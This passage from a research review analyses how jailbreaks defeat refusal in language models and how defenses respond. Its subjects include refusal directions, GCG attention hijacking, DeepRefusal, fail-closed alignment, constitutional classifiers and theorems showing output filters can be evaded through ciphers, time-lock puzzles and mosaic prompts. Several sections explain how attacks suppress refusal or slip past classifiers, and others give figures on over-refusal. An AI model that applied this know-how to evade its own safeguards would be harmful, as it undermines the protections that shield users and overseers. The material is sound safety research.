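In the researchers' own comparison, the full method gave no more robustness on average than training on the prompt alone. Across the three attacks they used, prompt-only training had the same average ASR on Llama (0.120) and a slightly lower one on Qwen (0.147 against 0.173). The researchers had judged that it would be insufficient because some attacks suppress harm recognition in the prompt, which leaves no signal to connect to refusal, and the harm becomes visible only in the answer. But prompt-only training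 did better than the full method against CodeAttack, the attack that best fits this argument. The full method's advantage was in over-refusal. In one test on Qwen, it refused 2.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 5.7% for prompt-only training.

The same comparison shows how much of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. Training with only the two extra terms, and no loss on the harm and refusal signals, cut the average ASR on Llama from 0.492 to 0.233, about 70% of the full method's reduction. On Qwen, it achieved about half of the full method's reduction.

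The joint drop in PAIR, PAP and DeepInception is weak evidence at best that they have a shared cause. The training acted on layers 25 to 28 of Llama and taught the model to write refusals, so it could have strengthened the final stage against attacks with quite different origins. CodeAttack's resistance is a one-way dissociation. The researchers attribute it to the attack activating neither signal, which gives the training little to amplify.

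The method also worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and CodeAttack was again the hardest attack to stop. Attackers who could modify the model's weights undid the protection by training it on about 160 harmful examples. The researchers didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

### Attention to the harmful request

The best candidate for a shared upstream cause is probably "attention slipping". Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, propose that jailbreaks draw the model's attention away from the harmful request, so that too little information about it reaches the point where the answer begins. They measured an attention rate:

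attention rate = attention on the request with the jailbreak / attention on the request without it

For each head, attention is measured from the last token of the prompt to the tokens of the request. The team ran GCG, the optimized-suffix attack, on 100 harmful requests and four models. On Gemma2-9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the suffix search to about 0.3 at the end.

Some drop is inevitable, because a head's attention always adds up to 1 and any added text takes a share. That may explain why the rate starts at 0.8, but not why it falls to 0.3, since the suffix had 60 tokens throughout.

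AutoDAN (which evolves jailbreak templates) and many-shot jailbreaking don't pass through such a clear series of stages, so the team replaced part of each finished jailbreak with the letter "x" and varied how much. The more of the jailbreak they left intact, the more often it succeeded and the lower the attention rate was. This is suggestive, but meaningful text might draw more attention than a row of x's even if it was harmless.

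Hu and colleagues also built a defense that concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens, and it made jailbreaks fail more often. This doesn't supply the missing intervention, because they give two possible explanations and only the first would support slipping attention as the cause. Attention may return to the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or it may concentrate on the surrounding text, so that the model loses track of the request and writes something harmless.

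A month earlier, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, had run stronger causal tests on GCG alone, mostly on Gemma2-2B. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens at the end of the prompt, which made nearly all of them fail. Blocking the suffix's other connections stopped them only occasionally. They also copied attention's output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and in most cases the failed attack then succeeded. So for GCG, the template tokens come close to screening off the suffix from the outcome.

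The team also measured how much the suffix contributes to what attention writes at the last template token:

dominance = (y_suffix · y) / (y · y)

Here y is everything attention writes there and y_suffix is the part that comes from the suffix. If y is (4, 2) and y_suffix is (3, 2), the dominance is 16/20, or 0.8.

The researchers compared GCG suffixes with other text in the same position, including random words, historical facts, formatting instructions, and a handcrafted jailbreak that orders the model to cooperate. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other texts and suppressed the harmful request's contribution far more. Suffixes that worked on many requests tended to have higher dominance (rank correlation 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest). The correlation held even among attempts that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

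To weaken the effect, the team scaled down the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions dropped by at most one percentage point.

The two studies are compatible if many jailbreaks draw some attention away from the request and GCG draws away much more than the others. But the causal evidence covers only GCG, and the comparison with a handcrafted jailbreak gives some reason to doubt that other jailbreaks depend on this step as much. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave it to future work whether the mechanism extends to other kinds of attack. A fairly simple test would be to apply the same suppression to AutoDAN, many-shot and role-play prompts and count the refusals.

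Attention slipping is also unlikely to explain every family of jailbreaks. It concerns attention from the end of the prompt to the request, so it can't easily explain jailbreaks that already hide the harm within the request. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive prompts often had no harm signal at the request's last token. A persuasive rewrite or a cipher also replaces the original request, leaving no separate text for attention to slip away from.

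### Disabling neurons that resist one attack

The case study in *NeuroBreak* comes closest to comparing several families of jailbreaks with one intervention inside the model. A security researcher used the system to identify neurons in Llama-3-8B that matter for resisting AutoDAN but not for ordinary text, and switched them off. The model's defenses against human-written jailbreaks and GPTFuzzer fell much more than its defense against TAP. TAP also followed a different course through the layers. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and the human-written jailbreaks all put a template in front of the request, while TAP uses a second model to rewrite it. The researcher concluded from this contrast that only some families share a failure pathway.

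The intervention made the model weaker, so it directly shows that some of the same neurons help resist AutoDAN, human-written jailbreaks and GPTFuzzer. It doesn't show that those attacks succeed by disabling these neurons. To test that, one would hold the neurons at their values from the plain request and see whether all three attacks fail.

The dissociation from TAP is also one-way. TAP may take a different route, or the model's defense against it may depend on many more neurons, so that losing a few matters less. To complete the comparison, the expert would need to switch off the neurons that matter most against TAP and check whether the defense against AutoDAN still works.

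## What strengthening refusal inside the model can guarantee

A developer who wants to stop jailbreaks may not mind if their causes remain unknown. If all jailbreaks end by lowering the same refusal signal, it seems enough to protect that signal:

1. Every successful jailbreak lowers the refusal signal.
2. The defense keeps the signal as strong as it is on a plain harmful request.
3. So no jailbreak succeeds.

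The first step has reasonable support. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured the refusal direction under six attacks, including optimized suffixes, human-written templates and persuasion. On average all six weakened it, by up to 83%. (The active refusal signal that *HARC* found under PAIR is a counterexample.)

But the first step of the argument describes attacks on an undefended model, and the argument needs two more conditions. Weakening the protected signal has to be the only way an attack can get an answer late in the model's computation, so that the model never answers a harmful request while the signal is at full strength. The defense also has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a signal that is always on makes the model refuse both.

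### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction stops refusal. A chain also fails when one link breaks, but that doesn't mean it has only one link. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until it met two requirements:

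- Monotonic scaling: the more of the direction one adds to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse.
- Surgical ablation: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, and leaves its behavior on harmless ones unchanged.

They then searched for whole regions in which every direction meets both requirements. Such a region is a cone, the set of all mixtures

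r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one, and the λ's are zero or positive but not all zero. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the larger cones more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models.

A multidimensional refusal cone can come from a single mechanism. For example, suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its residual stream add up to at least 1.5, and a harmful request produces (1, 1). Removing either number leaves a sum of 1, so the model answers. Adding 2 to either number makes the model refuse a harmless request that started at (0, 0). Removing or adding any positive mixture of the two directions has the same effects, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though it decides whether to refuse from one sum.

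Wollschläger and colleagues were aware that perpendicular directions can be connected. When they removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, the usual one also became weaker in later layers, and the reverse happened too. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, in every layer considered,

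cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

Here x is the residual stream, and "without μ" means the experimenter also removes μ in all earlier layers. For instance, if x has a cosine of 0.3 with λ in layer 12, that cosine must still be 0.3 after μ is removed.

The search found several directions that nearly satisfy this condition, both with the usual refusal direction and with each other. Removing any one of them made the models answer harmful requests far more often than removing a random direction did, though each new direction tended to be less effective than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once was more effective than removing one, and removing four or more was more effective than removing the usual direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

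This counts against the first condition. The independent directions were chosen so that removing one leaves the usual refusal direction about as strong as before, yet the model often answers after the removal. A defense that only kept the usual direction at its normal strength would have nothing to restore. Prompts can also weaken the independent directions. Optimized suffixes that weakened one of them succeeded 36% of the time, although they may have weakened the usual direction too.

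The researchers' conclusion that the directions belong to "multiple distinct mechanisms" is less certain. They enforced independence only in the first 90% of the layers, so the directions could still feed into a single decision in the last 10%. They also trained all the directions toward the same target answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

This is all consistent with the single-direction result. On Llama 3 8B, removing the usual direction raised the attack success rate from 2.9% to 79.7%, and removing the team's own optimized direction raised it to 80.3%. Removing one direction is enough to switch refusal off, but more than one direction works.

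Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied a different kind of variety. Models also decline requests that are harmless, for example because a question leaves out essential information or assumes that the model has a body. The researchers computed one direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. (The four styles of refusal in the paper's opening illustration are examples from this larger set.)

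The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, but as with the jailbreak vectors, much of that similarity could come from the baseline that most of them share. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were much closer to each other. On Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crime had a cosine of 0.92, according to the first version of Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026).

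When the researchers removed the safety direction, refusals of most harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. So the single-direction result again holds for the refusals that matter most to a jailbreaker. The first version described Llama as an exception with "redundant paths" that survived the ablation. The revised version uses a slightly different Llama model, chooses the layer for the ablation by a systematic search, and reports that refusals collapse in Llama too. The apparent redundancy may have come from removing a poorly chosen direction.

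### The trigger problem

Joad and colleagues also strengthened refusal on every prompt, regardless of its content. They used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model handled half of each group correctly. On Gemma, adding any of the eleven directions at full strength made the model refuse at least 98% of the prompts it should refuse, but also at least 88% of the harmless ones. Overall accuracy was 50% to 55%, hardly better than the unsteered model's 50%.

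The trigger problem is that restoring refusal on every prompt blocks all attacks that work by suppressing it, but also makes the model refuse every legitimate request. The proposal to defend models by subtracting jailbreak vectors could have the same problem.

Coalson and Hong show how well restoring the refusal direction can work when somebody already knows that the prompt is an attack. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing parts of its text, succeeded on 82% of harmful requests against a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training. It weakened that model's refusal direction by 96%. Restoring the direction reduced the success rate to zero, while a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. This supports the claim that the refusal signal was missing, but Coalson and Hong report no matching test on harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show that a deployed defense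 could restore the signal selectively.

A selective defense inside the model needs a sign that the request is harmful. It can't use the late refusal signal, because the attack has just lowered it. The obvious alternative is the model's upstream recognition of harm, but jailbreak families may differ in how they affect it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, for example, found that the harm signal nearly always survived optimized suffixes but often disappeared under persuasion.

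Imagine a defense that restores refusal perfectly whenever it recognizes harm, and test it on 100 jailbreaks from each of three families, all of which succeed without it. The numbers are invented:

| Setting | Suffixes recognized | Role-play recognized | Persuasion recognized | Average ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious trigger | 98% | 90% | 50% | 20.7% | 2% |
| Sensitive trigger | 99% | 96% | 75% | 10.0% | 10% |
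| Always on | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Doubling the strength of the restored signal would not change the results in this table, because every remaining success comes from a prompt that did not trigger the defense. Only a better trigger would help, and lowering the threshold of the current one causes many more wrongful refusals. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, moving from the cautious to the sensitive setting adds 80,000 of them.

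The average also depends on which attacks the tester picks. With 250 suffixes, 25 role-play prompts and 25 persuasive ones, the cautious trigger would have an ASR of 6.7%, but an attacker who knew about the weakness would use persuasion and succeed half the time. The recognition rates may also fall once attackers respond to the defense. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that a detector based on internal representations was much weaker against attackers who had adapted to it.

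### Random ablation during training

Instead of adding a separate trigger, a developer can train the model itself, as *HARC* did, and leave it to learn when to refuse. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced one such method, DeepRefusal, in September 2025. The idea is to simulate the late effect of a jailbreak by removing the refusal direction, and to train the model to refuse anyway:

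1. Compute the refusal direction r̂ once, before training, by Arditi and colleagues' method.
2. At each training step, select every layer with probability p. Within the selected layers, select every token position with probability p.
3. At the selected places, remove the component along r̂.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests despite the ablation, and to answer harmless ones.
5. In some examples, put the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learns to stop after a bad start.

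In symbols, the activation h at a given layer and token becomes

h′ = h − Q M (r̂ · h) r̂

where Q is 1 if the method selected the layer, M is 1 if it selected the token, and each is 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, the setting the researchers prefer, each place loses its refusal component a quarter of the time. The model can't rely on finding the signal at any one place, so it has to produce it again elsewhere or learn to refuse by other means.

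On Llama 3 8B, training reduced the attack success rate from 24% to 2% for GCG's optimized suffixes, from 7% to zero for human-written templates, and from 87.1% to 0.2% for CodeAttack. Removing the refusal direction succeeded on 92.5% of requests before training and 0.2% afterward, even when the direction was recomputed from the trained model. The model also resisted attacks that removed alternative directions built with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, but the team tested this only on Llama 3.

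Strengthening refusal clearly failed in two cases. CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, down from 86.5%, and removing the newly computed refusal direction still worked on 36.9% of requests to Llama 2 7B.

The second failure is easier to understand from what happened on Llama 3 as the researchers varied p:

| p | CodeAttack ASR | ASR with original direction removed | ASR with new direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
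|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

("Original" means the direction computed before the training, and "new" the one computed after it. The harmless requests come from two benchmarks of questions that tend to provoke over-refusal.)

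At p = 0.3, the model still refuses most requests when its original refusal direction is removed, but removing the new direction still jailbreaks it on 73.5% of them. The training seems to have moved refusal to a different direction without making it much less dependent on any single one. CodeAttack almost never works at this setting. If it worked by suppressing whichever direction the model currently uses, it should still succeed often, so it probably doesn't suppress the new one. A drop in ASR therefore doesn't show that the model can refuse without a refusal direction.

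Over-refusal rises with p, from 20% to nearly half of the test questions. At the preferred setting, it ranged from 8.5% to 30.5% across models. Xie and colleagues don't give figures for the original models on this test, so we don't know how much the whole procedure increased over-refusal. They write that reducing it depends on high-quality training data for that purpose, and that results vary with a model's size, architecture and earlier training.

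### Training several refusal directions

A fail-closed lock stays shut when the power goes out, while a fail-open one releases the door. Coalson and Hong argue that present models fail open, because losing one refusal direction is enough to make them comply. Their method, published in February 2026, trains the model to keep refusing after it has lost several. It repeats these steps ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, using Wollschläger and colleagues' search method.
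2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Remove every direction on the list, at all layers and tokens, while the model processes harmful requests.
4. Train the model to refuse under these conditions. On harmless requests, leave the activations alone and train the model to stay close to its original answers.

The third step prevents the model from going back to an earlier direction. Suppose the residual stream is (5, 3, 2) and the first two directions correspond to its first two numbers. The second round then leaves (0, 0, 2), so the model has to learn to refuse using only the 2. After the ten rounds, the researchers keep the version with the lowest attack success rate on a small validation set.

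They tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against GCG, AutoDAN (evolved templates), PAIR (rewriting by a second model), human-written templates, PAP (persuasion) and FlipAttack. The first three attacks could optimize their prompts against the defended models. Coalson and Hong retested DeepRefusal as well, along with latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains it to resist. These are averages over the five models:

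| Defense | ASR, all six attacks | ASR, PAIR | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 23.9% | 92.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 10.9% | 59.6% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 9.3% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 2.3% | 79.6% |

The last column covers 50 questions that sound dangerous but aren't. The paper's headline figure of 88.5% compliance with harmless prompts averages this column with a test on ordinary instructions, nearly all of which the models answer. On the 50 questions alone, refusals rose from 7.6% to 20.4%, and training had included other questions from the same benchmark. Even so, the fail-closed models answer many more of these questions than models with the other two defenses. Their average ASR is slightly lower than LAT's, but the difference narrowly misses statistical significance.

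The best evidence for redundancy comes from Llama 3 8B. Removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, where each round removed only the latest direction, the rate rose to 97%. Adding any one of three of the ten directions alone made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless instructions.

The ten directions found in training don't include every direction that matters. The researchers found another in the finished Llama 3 model, and removing it produced harmful answers to 17% of requests. The last five of the ten show almost no activity on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that directions can't capture, but they don't claim to fully explain why the method works.

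They also list practical limits. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and none of the models writes out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning models may refuse by different mechanisms, so the method might not carry over to them directly.

### Which causes each defense covers

Both methods train on plain harmful requests, not jailbreak prompts, while disabling part of the model's refusal mechanism. Any harm recognition outside the removed directions therefore stays intact throughout training. The model learns to refuse when it has recognized harm but lost some of its refusal signals, and it gets no practice with requests whose harm it has failed to recognize.

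| What prevents the refusal | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes harm, but the attack suppresses a refusal direction | Trains for it, with one direction | Trains for it, with up to ten directions |
| The answer has already begun in a compliant tone | Trains for it | Doesn't train for it |
| The model doesn't recognize the harm | Doesn't train for it | Doesn't train for it |

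The second row concerns prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. DeepRefusal reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 86.8% to 0.4%. Without the training examples that start with a harmful answer, the rate was still 83.7%, so the protection comes from those examples and not from the random ablation. Fail-closed alignment greatly reduced prefilling's success on three models, but on Llama 3 8B the attack still worked more than 83% of the time, even though the method had its lowest ASR against the six prompt-based attacks (0.5%) on that model. Evidently, a model with several refusal directions can still be vulnerable to attacks that act once its answer has begun.

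The third row is harder to assess. Five sirens connected to one smoke detector protect against a broken siren, but none will sound if the detector misses the smoke. The fail-closed model may have a similar weakness if its five active directions depend on one upstream source, such as harm recognition. No attack fully suppressed the five directions in Llama 3 8B, as Coalson and Hong emphasize, but the attacks weakened all five, by 10% to 58%. A shared source would explain why the directions weakened together, though the same pattern could arise if each attack disturbs them separately.

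The results for particular attacks don't settle whether they succeed because the model fails to recognize harm. CodeAttack's success on Mistral fits that explanation, since *HARC* found both the harm and refusal signals weak under that attack on another model. A defense that suppresses harmful activations directly, without relying on refusal, did much better against CodeAttack on Mistral (15.4%), which also fits. DeepRefusal's difficulty with PAIR fits too, but PAIR can keep revising its prompts against the defended model, and that alone may explain the difficulty.

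FlipAttack also disguises the request. It is the main weakness of fail-closed alignment on Gemma 2 9B, where it still succeeded 21.5% of the time, but DeepRefusal stopped it completely on the same model. Defenses have barely been tested against ciphers, because the undefended models in Coalson and Hong's study almost never gave harmful answers to encoded requests, which left little for a defense to improve.

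When one of these defenses does stop a disguised request, the model may have learned to recognize the harm, or it may now refuse anything in that format. Both papers test over-refusal only on ordinary questions, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A better test would put harmless requests into the same code templates, reversed text and role-play scripts, and count how many the defended model still answers.

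## What filtering the model's output can guarantee

Defenses inside the model work only if the model detects that something is harmful. A developer can also run a separate classifier on the model's output. However a jailbreak works, a harmful answer has to leave the model as text, and the classifier evaluates that text. This final common pathway helps the defender, who doesn't need to know why the model complied.

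The trigger problem is also easier for an output filter, because a disguised request often leads to an undisguised answer. *HARC* found that even the attacked model represents the harm again once it is writing the answer.

### Stopping an answer partway

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) distinguishes full detection, in which the filter waits for the complete answer, from partial detection, in which it can stop the model midway. Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so they need partial detection.

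*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. At every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates at the ends of the first three sentences would be 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70. The user sees two sentences and most of the third. A fourth sentence might have lowered the estimate to 0.30, but the system has already stopped the answer. Because one high estimate is enough to stop an answer, the researchers score the classifier later in training on its highest estimate so far instead of its current one.

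Training is harder than it sounds, because a harmful answer can begin exactly like a harmless one. If each training example has one label for the whole text, the classifier learns to give the shared opening a probability of about 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Anthropic's follow-up has a solution for one type of classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give each token this weight in the training loss:

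w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the classifier's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all scored tokens. A positive score means "harmful". If a harmful text has scores of −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, so the classifier is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless text, the formula puts most of the weight on the highest score, which is the most likely false alarm.

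*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to forecast how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are. It reports that this filter makes more timely stops and misses fewer harmful answers than a comparable filter that looks for the point where the text turns harmful.

### What the guarantee covers

Filtering the model's output guarantees that no user receives the harmful part of a text if the classifier flags the text before that part reaches the user. This holds whatever led the model to write the text, so it covers known jailbreaks, jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, and models that never learned to refuse. It doesn't cover harmful texts that the classifier misses or flags too late.

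Stated this way, the guarantee is true almost by definition, and its usefulness depends on how large D is. Nobody can list the texts in D, so researchers estimate its size by attacking the filter.

The guarantee also depends on the software around the classifier. During Anthropic's first tests, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question.

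### Tests of the first version

To train the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A model without safety training generated examples of each kind, and the team varied them using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. The finished system had one classifier for the prompt and another whose only input was the model's output.

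The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, although nine reports showed this level of detail for more than six questions.

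This is a strong result for a system that nobody could deploy, because the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

The team then built a less strict version for chemical weapons. On automated attacks that used techniques held out from training, the classifiers raised the share of blocked attempts from 14% to 95%. The refusal rate in 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for chemistry questions. Running the model took 23.7% more compute. No human attackers targeted this version, so the 95% applies to attacks that couldn't adapt to it.

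Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human attacks against different combinations of defenses:

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

(The first figure is probably so low because many attackers had reworded the questions until they no longer asked for the harmful information.)

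The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The paper doesn't give a figure for the output classifier without the input classifier, which would be the most direct measure of output filtering.

### Answers in disguise

A classifier can't judge a text that it can't decode. In further testing by Anthropic, attackers got models to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, or to answer in metaphors that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Zhu, Wang and colleagues write in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks they studied use ciphers to disguise both input and output, though their catalog marks disguised output for only eight.

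For a filter that sees only the output, this problem has no complete solution. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove it roughly as follows:

1. Assume that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer when the user asks for it.
2. Assume that a coded text is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it.
3. Take any harmful text and any harmless one. Some reversible code turns the first into the second.
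4. A filter that sees the harmless text can't know whether the user has that code.
5. So it has to treat both texts alike, and the only consistent policies are to permit every output or none.

The theorem rules out certainty, but a filter could still catch most disguises people actually use. The theorem's hardest cases are also unrealistic. An attacker can use a code that turns one particular harmful text into a soup recipe only if they can specify the code, which may require already knowing the text. As Glukhov and colleagues note, a real attacker usually has to choose a code without knowing the answer in advance. The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that reads the prompt as well as the output, since the prompt may contain the code.

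Anthropic made this change in the successor, where Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that first reads the prompt and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. Their first reason is that coded language is easier to recognize next to the prompt that set up the code. Their second is that when an attacker scatters pieces of a request through a long document, the harm often becomes visible only when the model starts to reassemble them.

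They compared four systems, again with human attackers. A "high-risk" jailbreak is one that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Compute for the filter | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
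| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last two systems save money by screening all traffic with a lightweight first stage and sending only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the model writing the answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system combines their scores with nearly equal weights. The final system is therefore not purely a text filter, since it also uses the model's activations.

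The first row also qualifies the result from 2025. Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the prototype, which used strict thresholds, but attackers found four that answered all eight questions when the thresholds were suitable for deployment. These took a self-reported average of 27 hours each.

The exchange classifier had about half as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt as the output classifier it replaced, but this is weaker evidence that reading the prompt helps than it appears. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of their 15 jailbreaks about a quarter of the time by chance. It was also a larger model, which could explain some of the improvement. If we pool the three newer systems (8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts), their difference from the output classifier would arise by chance only 4% to 5% of the time, though the questions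 and rewards changed between rounds.

The figures for false refusals have a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design's rate was only 0.073% in their own test. The reduction in compute is much clearer.

No attacker in the program found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. According to a footnote, outside experts did find some for the version with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

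### What reading the prompt costs

Because an output-only classifier doesn't receive the prompt, an attacker can influence it only through the answer, which also has to remain useful. An exchange classifier also receives the prompt, which the attacker writes. D is then a set of prompt-and-answer pairs, and the same harmful answer may be inside D with one prompt and outside it with another. The guarantee no longer covers every cause, because some prompts may work by confusing the filter.

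This seems to happen in practice. Boundary Point Jailbreaking automatically searches for text that, when placed before a question, makes a classifier misjudge the exchange. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic ran it against the company's deployed classifier with 25 harmful biology prompts. The classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of the exchanges, depending on the model. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks almost never got past it. The researchers suggest that the added text steers the classifier, while the model ignores the text and answers the question.

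The test is small, and the evasion rate doesn't show how many of the unblocked answers were harmful. A search like this presumably takes many attempts, which a provider could notice by monitoring accounts. The result is still serious, because earlier versions of the system had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks fairly well.

### Harm that is hard to judge

Reading both prompt and answer doesn't make perfect filtering possible either. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this with time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that reading it takes a long computation. (Two of these researchers, Ball and Kreuter, also worked on the jailbreak-vector experiment.)

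The classic puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n after each squaring. With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 5, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can replace the exponent 2⁵ = 32 with 12, its remainder on division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. They then compute 2¹², which also leaves 4 on division by 33. This shortcut saves nearly all the work when there are a trillion squarings, though none when there are five. Cryptographers assume that no comparable shortcut exists for people who don't know the two primes.

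The paper's main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. It assumes there are puzzles that a model has time to solve but a much faster filter doesn't. A harmful request can then be hidden in such a puzzle so that a specially built model can read it, but no such filter can distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out using a filter as powerful as the model or catching the answer, which might be in plain English, so it is partly an argument for filtering outputs.

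Another theorem covers output filters, including those that see the prompt and run for longer than the model. For every model M, there is a modified model M′ and a definition of harm such that the outputs of M′ are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from those of M. In the proof, M′ hides a message in its random choices between words, and harm is defined by that message. Reading the message requires solving a puzzle that would take any efficient filter far too long.

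Both M′ and the definition of harm are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone can evade a filter on an ordinary model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues say that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to judge. Someone who wants usable instructions would gain little from M′'s output because, like the filter, they couldn't read the hidden message without the secret primes. The theorem is more relevant to harm that appears only in an output's consequences. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

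Filtering is also difficult when the model's output is a computer program. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property, such as being malicious. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly it doesn't apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't verify, though such a filter would block a lot of useful code.

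### Harm divided among several answers

If an attacker divides a harmful task into harmless questions, a filter may be right to allow each answer. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. It works against any filter that checks conversations one at a time, even if every decision is correct.

They also describe an extreme case in which a filter permits only two different outputs. A user could in principle still have the model send a forbidden text one bit at a time, with one output standing for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. The attack assumes that the model follows such instructions without error and that no input filter blocks them. Ordinary mosaic prompts instead require the attacker to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, which many people who would need a model's help don't know.

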